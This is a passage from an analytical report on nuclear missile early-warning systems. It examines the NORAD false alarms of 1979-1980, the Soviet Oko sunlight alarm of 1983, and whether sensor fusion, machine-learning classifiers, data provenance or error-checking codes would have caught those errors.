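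The theory also requires classifiers that make independent errors, and Rao and his co-authors acknowledge that many applications, including their own, do not meet this condition. Classifiers trained on the same archive tend to make errors on the same examples. Fusion can still work well, as it did at a radiochemical plant where researchers used gamma-ray measurements to tell when plutonium and neptunium targets were dissolving. Combining eight varied classifiers, and switching between them according to the time window, raised detection from 70 to 95 per cent and cut the false-positive rate from 20 to 5 per cent. However, the plant can repeat the process and check the answers, which nobody can do with a nuclear attack.

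Rao, Hooper and Ladd-Lively compared adding classifiers with adding detectors in *On Feature, Classifier and Detector Fusers for 235U Signatures*. They placed 21 radiation detectors around a weak uranium source and trained eight types of classifier to tell whether the source was present. Combining measurements from several detectors generally reduced errors, most for the seven detectors farthest from the source, but the gains eventually levelled off.

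Combining several classifiers on one detector's measurements was less reliable. For the farthest detectors, the combinations had the lowest error on the training data but did worse on new data than two of the individual classifiers, because they had overfitted, or learned quirks of the training data. The experiment was small, and more training data narrowed the gap. Still, the results suggest that adding another sensor is more likely to help than adding another algorithm for the same sensor, particularly when real examples are as scarce as they are in missile warning.

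### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology is an institutional rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physics must confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. A spent rocket body can cause a false alarm on radar, but it has no burning engine for the satellite to detect. Because the two sensors have different causes of false alarms, their errors should be close to independent. Two infrared satellites would offer less protection, even if they view the same spot from different angles.

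The rule became possible when the United States added satellites to its radars. In the 1960s, the northern radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites were expected to give more. According to The Space Review, their infrared detection could also serve as a check on the radars and reduce the risk of false alarms. The first Defense Support Program satellite was launched in 1971. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)* reports that four of these satellites had detected 1,014 missile launches by mid-1973. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater described dual phenomenology as a critical design feature that had been in place for many years.

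In 2011, the Strategic Command instruction still defined warning coverage as the ability to detect launches with both infrared and radar. Each type of sensor received a "green" rating if it covered at least 75 per cent of the threat area, so a green rating could leave up to a quarter of the area without that sensor.

Following the rule means waiting for the second sensor, which Marsh estimates takes three to seven minutes. In the worked example, the second sensor's result changes a 9 per cent probability to either 90 per cent or 0.5 per cent. A leader who has 20 minutes would learn a great deal by waiting, but the same wait might leave no time to decide if the missile came from a nearby submarine. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's choice between warning a decision-maker now and waiting for more signals. The best time to warn depends on how fast the crisis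 is moving and whether the signals are independent or correlated.

Dual phenomenology can't remove every false alarm. Barrett points out that it doesn't screen out faults that arise outside the satellites and radars, such as the faulty chip of June 1980. It also doesn't help when the missile is real but isn't part of a nuclear attack, as in the Soviet training launches of March 1980. Barrett gives the example of an American ICBM converted to carry a conventional warhead. Radar would confirm that the missile exists, but that confirmation is about as likely in a conventional strike as in a nuclear attack.

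War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes further evidence from satellites that detect nuclear explosions. A distinctive flash at the end of a missile's track would show that the warhead was nuclear. But this evidence arrives only after a warhead explodes, so it can't help a leader who wants to launch before then.

New weapons may make it harder to confirm satellite warnings with radar. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American aerospace think tank, argues that ground radars cannot track low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to provide warning. If so, commanders would have to wait longer for radar confirmation or act on satellite data alone.

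Fusion software could also weaken the dual phenomenology rule. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably lacks such a rule, although it has built the radars and infrared satellites. Chinese military researchers have written about merging sensor data into a single assessment, and Richter and Tom worry that operators could then lose track of which sensors detected what. Under time pressure, operators might accept a high-confidence fused assessment in place of two separate confirmations.

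The evidence about China is indirect, mainly technical papers and military writings that stress speed, and Richter and Tom say that high confidence isn't possible. Research on fusion doesn't reveal launch procedures, and the United States is pursuing fusion too, including in FORGE. Richter and Tom's concern about the software is more convincing than their conclusion about Chinese policy, because the example of added scores shows how a single total can hide a disagreement between sensors. The signs they list that would point to dual phenomenology in China include separate assessments for each type of sensor and fused results that serve only as advice. Separate assessments would also keep disagreements between sensors visible.

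### The Pentagon's request for fusion software

The US Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software that combines many more sources. Its request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. The software would fuse radar data, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of missile threats and threats in space. It would also issue alerts with confidence scores, either for people to review or for automated systems to act on.

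This is only a request, and the first product would be a prototype. The text doesn't mention nuclear warning, and Military Times presents the project as a tool for missile defence in wartime. Similar software could still be useful in an early-warning system, so the requirements are worth examining.

The request requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, even during bursts of about five gigabytes a minute. It calls for better accuracy than existing systems but sets no maximum rate of false positives or missed missiles. Meeting the five-second limit would save little time in nuclear warning, where the longest wait is for the missile to come within range of a radar.

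Including intelligence reports creates a further problem, because a commander may count them twice. Suppose that intelligence about a crisis has a likelihood ratio of 100. Combining it with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and one satellite report, the software would correctly calculate a 90 per cent probability of attack. A commander who has read the same intelligence might assume that this figure reflects only sensor data and raise it to account for the crisis. Applying the ratio of 100 again would give 99.9 per cent, although only one sensor had detected anything. The Defense Innovation Unit requires the software to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, so a commander with time to read them could notice the overlap.

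## False data inside the warning computers: NORAD in 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers reported large Soviet attacks while its satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The crews could not quickly tell from NORAD's display whether a number came from a satellite, a test program or a broken chip.

### A simulated attack on the live displays

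In 1979 NORAD was installing a new computer system, the 427M, which GAO later reported had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. NORAD was still developing the software and tested it within the live warning system. It had asked for a separate test computer but didn't get one because of a lack of funds, according to a message summarised in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

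On 9 November NORAD ran one of these tests. The U.S. Space Force describes it as a simulated Third World War, with hundreds of artificial launch messages, that staff meant to run on an off-line backup system. Instead, the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a Top Secret report that survives with a cover note, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

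According to Brown, the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 ballistic missiles. NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon's command centre called a Threat Assessment Conference.

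Officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed discrepancies in less than a minute, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's staff noticed them after about a minute. The infrared satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles.

Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment, and three minutes as the time the data was reaching the live system. The two accounts may use different start and end points.

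By then ten fighters had taken off. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the President or Brown on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that the nuclear forces had not gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, however, writes that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert. Brown's account is probably more accurate, because he reported to the President within two weeks and many crews would have known if he was wrong.

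### Was it a training tape?

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. UPI (2019) and Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) repeat versions of this story. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. A State Department cable from that month mentioned part of a test tape but no operator error. So there may well have been a tape, but the evidence that someone loaded the wrong one is weak.

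Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that after four months investigators had been unable to reproduce the fault in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because better training might stop people from loading the wrong tape but would not stop computers from passing test data to live displays by a route that nobody had found.

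Brown assured Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible. Under the rule, staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating and warning everyone concerned. But test data entered the system as real data twice more within four months, according to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

On 5 March 1980, during trials of a new Pave Paws radar on the west coast, the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. The next day, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia let test data go out as real. In their draft, the Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia, while the Pentagon's head of research blamed an incorrect order from the Buckley base in Colorado.

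NORAD recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. A general supervised each test. For the second, participants had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights in the command centre indicated that a test was under way, and everyone involved was on an open telephone line. These precautions did not prevent the errors but did limit their consequences.

NORAD then moved its software testing out of Cheyenne Mountain. A separate test centre, with its own equivalent of the 427M system, opened in September 1980. GAO put the cost at $16 million and concluded that this type of false alarm should not recur.

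### A chip that wrote 2s

The June 1980 alarms came from messages that NORAD used to test its communication lines. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format it would use to report an attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. According to Hart and Goldwater, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The errors appeared at random, in different parts of the message and at different command posts.

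Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the false alarms from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. The first sign came on 28 May 1980, when the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed no missiles. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody called a conference.

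The fault returned six days later, in the early hours of 3 June. The times in the table are Podvig's, in US Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | Strategic Air Command's display has cleared; crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
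| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon opens a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
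| 2:57 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |

The alarm lasted 32 minutes, although NORAD reported three minutes in that it had no detections. NORAD may have reported this even earlier. Hart and Goldwater describe a call from the Strategic Air Command to NORAD soon after the first numbers appeared, but Podvig found no other account that mentions the call.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 ICBMs that had all "already impacted".

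To find the fault, NORAD put its computers back into the 3 June configuration, and the false data reappeared on 6 June. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the Maryland post's showed 2,020. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). This time the Pentagon's conference lasted about two minutes, but the Strategic Air Command took another 13 minutes to end its alert.

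The chip may not be the whole explanation. Podvig notes that a chip writing 2s doesn't account for the six missiles on 6 June or the 9,000 on 28 May. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD had tested the suspected circuit but could not make it fail again. Carter marked that sentence with an exclamation mark. Still, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, attributes all three events to the chip and notes that they occurred with the same computer configuration.

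The June alarm may also be the source of a well-known story usually set in 1979. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in an early-morning call of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. The National Security Archive at first dated this call to 9 November 1979, but its *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a call to Brzezinski's assistant on 3 October 1979 about a false report of a single submarine-launched missile. Podvig connects the story with 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better.

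### Which checks would have caught the errors

The table compares four checks that could have run automatically. Only the first needs machine learning. The entries are judgements, since nobody has rerun the events with these checks in place.

| Check | November 1979 | March 1980 tests | June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the missile tracks | Probably no help | Probably no help | No tracks to classify |
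| Compare the display with direct sensor data | Catches the error | Probably no help | Catches the error |
| Verify where the data came from | Catches the error | Depends on where the test data entered | Catches the error |
| Check messages for corruption | No help | No help | Catches the error |

A track classifier at the satellite ground station would not have received the 1979 data, which entered the system at a later stage. A classifier at NORAD would probably have identified the data as an attack, because the test's designers had built the simulation to look like one. Since no real attack data exists, developers might even train a classifier on such simulations, which would teach it to label the exercise as an attack.

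In theory, a classifier could learn to tell simulated tracks from real ones, for example by detecting too little noise. But exercise designers try to make simulated tracks realistic, so this clue would become less reliable as the simulations improved.

**Comparing the display with the sensors** is much simpler. For each missile on the display, software looks for matching detections in the data directly from the satellites and radars, then counts the missiles that have none. Suppose NORAD's display alone had justified odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, or a probability of 91 per cent. If there was one chance in 1,000 that working sensors would all miss such a large attack, the lack of detections would cut the odds to 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent.

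Counting detections matters because the sensors might pick up a real launch during a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that these alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. An officer who asked only whether the satellites had detected a launch would then have been told yes. Software that matched each missile in the warning to a detection would have found one real launch and more than 200 reported missiles with no matching detection.

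This comparison would probably have failed in March 1980, because the test data entered at the radar and the satellite ground station, so the direct sensor data would have contained the same false missile. Waiting for data from a second type of sensor could still expose the error, but it would take several minutes.

**Data provenance** is a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. In its simplest form, every message carries a label such as "live" or "test", and the live display rejects anything labelled as a test. Such a label would have kept out the 1979 scenario as long as it stayed attached. But in March 1980, a switch in the wrong position made test data pass as real, and a simple label could fail in the same way.

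Modern systems can use digital signatures instead. Each sensor has a secret key, which it uses to calculate a signature from the contents of each message. The receiving computer checks the signature with a matching public key. Test equipment has a different key, so an operator cannot turn a test message into a live one by setting a switch incorrectly. If a chip later changes a 0 to a 2, the signature no longer matches the contents. But if engineers feed a simulated target into the radar itself, the radar will sign the result as genuine, so the test equipment also needs to mark its signals in a way that the radar's software preserves. (An adversary who could inject data before the signing step would have the same advantage.)

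Checking messages for corruption would have been enough to catch the error in June 1980. The simplest method is a parity bit, an extra binary digit that makes the number of 1s in a group even. In ordinary binary code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so changing a 0 to a 2 makes the number of 1s odd and reveals the error. A parity check would have missed a 0 that became a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001), because both have an even number of 1s.

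A cyclic redundancy check catches far more errors. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed value and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the remainders differ. In a simplified version that uses ordinary division by 97, a count of 0 has a remainder of 0. If a chip changes the count to 200, the receiver calculates a remainder of 6 and rejects the message. The real method uses a different kind of division, and with a 16-bit remainder only about one randomly corrupted message in 65,000 would pass.

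The sender must calculate the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part. If NORAD had calculated it afterwards, the remainder would have matched the corrupted count and the message would have passed the check.

All of these checks could also block a real warning. Equipment may lose its key, or an attack may damage the lines and garble genuine messages. Displaying a message that fails a check as unverified and requesting another copy would therefore be safer than deleting it.

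### What NORAD changed

Hart and Goldwater list parity and cyclic redundancy checks among the completed changes. NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. A new display showed NORAD's crew what the other posts were receiving. NORAD had no way of knowing this before, which helps explain why its assurances didn't end the first June alarm.

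NORAD also stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings and used an ordinary status message instead, so a chip that changed a digit in the test message could no longer produce a missile count. This may have been the best of the changes, because it removed the hazard and didn't depend on detecting an error in time.

The Strategic Air Command also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, in most circumstances he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. The comparison makes a false alarm less likely but takes time, and Hart and Goldwater stress that bombers have only a few minutes to escape a real attack.

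None of these remedies involved machine learning. GAO (1985) later attributed the false alarms to a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts.

### Anomaly detection for equipment faults

Machine learning could be more useful for finding failing equipment before it causes a false alarm. Anomaly detection software learns from past records how a system normally operates and flags anything unusual. It needs few examples of faults, which helps here because NORAD estimated that false data appeared only two or three times a year.

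The software should monitor the equipment, for example its voltages, message timing and error rates, or disagreements between copies of the same message. Monitoring the number of reported missiles would be much less useful. A jump from 0 to 2,000 is abnormal whether the data is false or the attack is real, so flagging it would do little to distinguish the two.

The six-second fault of 28 May is the strongest argument for this approach. It gave NORAD six days' warning, but investigators did not find the chip in time. Because the fault was intermittent, engineers could not count on reproducing it, but a system that continuously recorded every component might have captured it. A fixed rule that flagged any difference between the message NORAD prepared and the one a command post received would also have detected this fault. Learned models have a clearer advantage where the early signs are subtle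 or spread over many components.

Software that checked each of the 427M's 84 computers once a minute would make about 121,000 checks a day. Even a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 440 false flags a year, compared with two or three real incidents. Maintenance engineers could investigate one or two flags a day, but a warning crew should not dismiss a report of attack just because a flag coincided with it.

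### Does the technology matter?

Podvig concludes that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the technology. He also doubts that keeping a human in the loop guarantees much, citing how long the June alarms lasted even though people had access to sensor data that showed no attack.

Brown drew nearly the opposite lesson from November 1979, telling Carter that the system had worked because people could override the computers' mistakes. People did reach the right conclusion each time, and Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war in June. But the officers could override the computers only because the network gave them a second source of data. That dependence and the use of blank attack warnings to test the lines both support Podvig's point about design.

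The evidence about assumptions is also fairly strong. On 3 June, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were convinced that the data was wrong, yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. They explain the call as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous because the call set off further steps, including preparations to launch the Pacific airborne command post.

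The Strategic Air Command's behaviour on 6 June is harder to defend. The command posts had kept a telephone line open since the first alarm and knew that NORAD's equipment was producing false data, but the duty officer still sent the crews to their aircraft. This is a reasonable precaution if commanders assume that an attack could come at any moment, and an attacker might even see a known fault as an opportunity. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

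The realism of the displays does little to explain how the bomber crews responded. In November 1979 the false attack looked realistic, but by Brown's account no bombers went on alert. In June 1980 the displayed numbers were implausible, yet crews started their engines twice. The instruction to alert the bombers at any indication may explain the difference, but it isn't clear whether it already applied in 1979.

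Podvig goes too far if he means that technology hardly matters. A cyclic redundancy check in the right place would probably have prevented the June alarms, even with the same network, procedures and fear of a surprise attack. His argument is stronger against the idea that more sophisticated software would have solved the problem.

He also asks what would have happened if the operators had seen an assessment produced by artificial intelligence instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its result. The crude display helped the operators in 1980 because they could see that the missile counts jumped around and differed between posts. Software that turned those counts into a single probability of attack could have hidden both clues, and operators might have trusted it more than they should have.

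## Sunlight reported as missile launches: the Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite detected sunlight, and software on the ground classified it as missile launches from the United States. The error began at the sensor, unlike the computer failures at NORAD. A track classifier is meant to catch this kind of error, so the alarm is the best historical case for asking whether one would have helped.

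### How the Oko satellites watched for missiles

The satellite belonged to Oko (Russian for "eye"), the first Soviet system for detecting launches from space. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes long, narrow orbits that took each satellite from about 600 km above the Earth to about 39,700 km and back twice a day. Each satellite moved slowly near the top of its orbit, so it spent hours at a time high above northern Europe. From there it viewed the American missile fields at a slant, near the edge of the Earth's disc.

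With this view, a plume would stand out against dark space instead of sunlit ground, but only once the missile had climbed high enough. If the satellite is at an angle e above the horizon as measured from the missile, the missile appears against space when its altitude exceeds

h = R(1/cos e − 1),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. At 5 degrees the altitude is 24 km, which an ICBM reaches in about a minute. At 12 degrees it is about 140 km, not far below the point where the engines burn out. Podvig gives 12 degrees as the limit, which left each satellite about six useful hours a day.

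The slanting view also made light travel farther through the lower atmosphere, which absorbed some of it. This dimmed reflections from low clouds but hid missiles early in their flight. Forden, Podvig and Postol estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that a plume became visible at an altitude of 10 to 15 km in one likely infrared band and 30 to 40 km in another. The designers accepted not seeing roughly the first minute of flight in order to reduce false alarms.

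Soviet sensors could not distinguish a missile's plume from the Earth's surface, but Podvig doubts that this alone explains the choice of orbit. Planners wanted the system to detect a large ICBM attack from American territory, and it didn't have to cover submarines or isolated launches. The satellites also failed often. Only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. It therefore made little sense to put them in geostationary orbit, which was more expensive and would have kept each satellite above one point on the equator.

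The system needed at least four satellites to watch the missile fields around the clock. The designers knew that sunlight could blind the satellites, and they planned for nine partly so that it would be unlikely to blind every one in view at once.

Seven satellites were working in September 1983, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Forden and his co-authors had earlier counted nine. Podvig's list of launches supports the lower number, since one satellite had failed in August and another, launched in July, had never reached its working orbit. Each satellite was useful for six hours a day, so on average 1.75 of the seven had the missile fields in view at any moment.

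### Five launches that never happened

The satellites sent images to Serpukhov-15, a control centre south-west of Moscow, where a computer decided whether they showed a launch. Operators could also look at the images, but only as an additional check. Podvig writes in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) that the designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers.

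Shortly after midnight the computer reported a launch from the United States. Within a few minutes it had reported several more, enough for the system to issue a "missile attack" warning. It reported five launches in total.

Forden and colleagues reconstructed what probably happened. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and scattered high clouds may have been above the base. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors and sent far more light to the sensor. High clouds also have little air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds began to reflect the sun, the computer reported one launch after another.

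The paper presents this as a guess, and part of the geometry is doubtful. Midnight in Moscow is afternoon in Montana, when the late-September sun is 35 to 40 degrees above the horizon, but the satellite was probably no more than about 12 degrees above it. A level mirror reflects light at the same angle it arrives, so a flat sheet of cloud would have sent the reflection well above the satellite. Tilted ice crystals or uneven cloud tops could still have directed some of the light towards the satellite.

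A high-level commission reportedly concluded that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. This official explanation doesn't depend on an exact alignment. Podvig's source for the commission's findings is the 1993 memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and warning forces.

The software also seems to have treated five reports as a more serious warning than one. But sunlight caused all five, making them a common-cause failure in one satellite's data.

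Many retellings say that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. If it did, the rating probably measured how well the signal matched the program's description of a launch. Any bright, sudden source in an American missile field would match that description well, so a high rating would not have shown that the program could tell a missile plume from reflected sunlight.

### What Petrov had to go on

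Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The operators watching the pictures could not confirm a launch, and Petrov told the next command centre that he considered the alarm false.

Petrov's reasons are known mainly from interviews, including those by the American journalist David Hoffman for his book *The Dead Hand*. Petrov expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he thought an attack without warning was unlikely, even in a tense period. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had produced false alarms before. According to an account reposted by the AI Incident Database, Soviet ground radars had detected nothing.

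The small number of reported missiles was probably his best evidence, and the lack of radar detections was much weaker evidence. Forden and colleagues write that the radars could give Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning, so they could not have detected an ICBM in roughly the first half of its flight. The value of the visual check depends on how reliably operators could spot a real plume in those pictures, and nobody has published a figure for that.

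None of Petrov's main reasons came from the infrared signal. A classifier trained on satellite tracks would have had no information about American war plans or the system's poor record, so it would have had to find the error in the images.

### How much depended on him

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, for example, considered the episode the closest the United States had come to an accidental one. He argued that Soviet leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated if told that an attack was under way.

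Podvig praises Petrov's decision but thinks a launch was extremely unlikely in any case. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The first report also seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back. He could only add his judgement that it was wrong.

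Podvig's more important argument is that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. According to him, this was true both of the Soviet plan to retaliate after absorbing an attack and of the plan they were preparing in the early 1980s to launch while an attack was in progress. On a warning alone, leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which connects the system that carries launch orders but doesn't order a launch.

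Two earlier alarms give this some support. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran a computer in training mode during an official visit, without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a radar processed calibration data as a real American missile. Neither error activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

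There is less evidence about what senior officers thought that night. Podvig finds no sign that the General Staff considered acting, but he writes that almost no Soviet documents on such accidents are available. One semi-official history even dates the alarm to July 1983, probably by mistake. In 2022 Podvig wrote that someone would certainly have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this only likely, which seems more accurate. He also accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

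A preliminary command would have carried some risk because it removed one of the barriers to a launch at a time of great tension. Votintsev's account and the commission set up to report to the defence minister show that the military took the error seriously. Petrov probably shortened a dangerous episode, but the case that he prevented a war is weak.

### Could software have told a reflection from a plume?

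The table lists five kinds of evidence that could have shown that the signals were reflected sunlight. The times are estimates, measured from the supposed launch.

| Evidence | Sign of a reflection | Available in 1983? | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun angle | Sunlight could reach the sensor from that spot | Not recorded, but easy to calculate | 0 |
| Second satellite | Source is bright from only one direction | Only if another satellite was in view | 1–2 |
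| Motion | Source doesn't climb | Probably, in the images | 1–3 |
| Brightness over time | Source outlasts a missile's engines | Probably, in the images | More than 3 |
| Radar | No missile above the horizon | Yes | About 15 |

Motion is probably the best way to tell a missile from a sunlit cloud in a single satellite's images. A missile's plume first becomes visible at about the height of a high cloud, so one picture may not be enough to tell them apart. But the missile keeps climbing to about 200 km, while the cloud stays below about 15 km. The cloud can appear against dark space only if the satellite is within about 4 degrees of the horizon, as seen from the cloud.

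The sensor's resolution determines whether it could measure the climb. Forden and colleagues mention Russian detector arrays of about 1,000 pixels and estimate a field of view of 15 to 20 square degrees, or roughly 4 degrees across, for similar satellites. If the satellites of 1983 had comparable detectors, each pixel covered about 3 km at the distance of the missile fields. A missile climbing from 15 to 200 km would then have crossed more than 50 pixels, or five if the pixels were ten times coarser. However, Forden and colleagues are unsure whether such arrays were sensitive enough for use in space.

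**Brightness over time** can distinguish a missile from reflected sunlight, but this takes longer. A Minuteman's engines burn for about three minutes, and their brightness changes briefly when one stage stops and the next ignites. A reflection usually changes more smoothly and may last much longer. Oko transmitted its images continuously, so the ground computer should have had this record, but the images may not have been good enough to show the changes between stages.

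The computer could have calculated the sun angle without a sensor, using the time, the satellite's position and the location of the missile field. But a rule that covered only perfect mirror reflections might have missed this event, given the doubts about the geometry. A broader rule would cover many more hours of the year. If the software required stronger evidence throughout those hours, an attacker could calculate when the system was least likely to report a launch.

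### The problem of hindsight

A classifier's chance of catching the error depends heavily on when its developers trained it. PBS suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since Oko became operational the year before. A classifier trained before 26 September 1983 would therefore have had few labelled examples of such reflections, and perhaps none.

Podvig thinks the satellites of the late 1970s watched American test launches from Vandenberg in California, which would have supplied useful data on real missile plumes. In early 1981 the Soviet Union shifted the satellites' orbits to cover the operational missile fields, so an archive from those orbits would have spanned about two and a half years before the alarm. If strong reflections of this kind occurred at random once every five years on average, the chance that the archive held at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per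 cent.

Without such an example, a classifier might still have rejected the reflections if it had learned that missiles climb. A classifier that had instead learned to look for sudden brightness in a missile field might have mistaken them for launches. Both could have scored perfectly on the archive, since sudden brightness would have been an excellent sign of a launch until that night. Such a difference between the conditions in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

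After the alarm, developers could label the reflections and train a classifier to reject them. Forden and colleagues write that later changes to hardware and software filtered out these rare events, and that Russia built up an "enviable database of natural phenomena". A classifier trained on that database would very probably classify the 1983 signals correctly, but only because its training data would include labeled examples of such reflections.

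A fair test would use only data recorded before the alarm, and the developers would have to choose the features without knowing what went wrong. Adding the sun angle after reading about 1983 would build knowledge of the alarm's cause into the model. The Soviet system's designers knew that sunlight was a danger, so they could have thought of this feature beforehand, but they don't seem to have made adequate use of it in the software.

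### Three answers for three methods

A classifier using one satellite's images might have caught the error, but there is no good reason to be confident that it would have. It would have needed one to three minutes to measure the climb, and somewhat longer to notice that the source had not burned out. The warning went up the chain automatically, so the classifier's result would have come too late to stop the first report unless the software had held that report back. Holding it would also have delayed the report of a real attack by one to three minutes. An ordinary rule requiring the source to climb could have done much of the same filtering without machine learning.

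Combining the views of two satellites would have been more dependable. A missile's plume radiates in all directions, so a second satellite should detect it within a minute or two of launch, whereas a strong reflection reaches only a narrow range of directions. This check would not have required training on examples of the 1983 reflections.

It would have worked only if a second satellite had been in a useful position. Podvig writes that once the system had seven satellites, more than one watched the missile fields for most of the day, but the public accounts of the alarm mention only Cosmos 1382. Either no other satellite had a useful view at that moment, or the software didn't require two satellites to agree.

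Waiting for radar would almost certainly have exposed the error, but it would have taken about 15 minutes. According to Forden and his co-authors, the Soviet Union added satellites to extend its warning from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, so waiting for radar would have used up all the extra time the satellites were meant to provide. That delay was acceptable for a state that planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, but would have been much harder to accept for one that planned to launch on warning.

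### What changed after 1983

Besides changing the software, the Soviet Union added a second viewpoint in 1984 by placing an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, where it could watch the American missile fields continuously. Sunlight could blind this satellite too, but was unlikely to cause false detections in both it and a satellite high above Europe at the same moment.

Forden and his co-authors see the new satellite as consistent with their explanation of the alarm. The satellite is weak evidence, though, because the Soviet Union had applied for its orbital position in 1981 and originally planned to start using it in 1982. The alarm may have added urgency to an existing plan. The extra viewpoint was also missing from December 1986 to December 1987, when the position was empty.

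A second generation of satellites, first launched in 1991, could reportedly detect missiles against the Earth's surface, but Russia never completed that system. In May 2001 a fire at Serpukhov-15 cut off contact with all four Oko satellites then working in high elliptical orbits, and Russia recovered only one of them.

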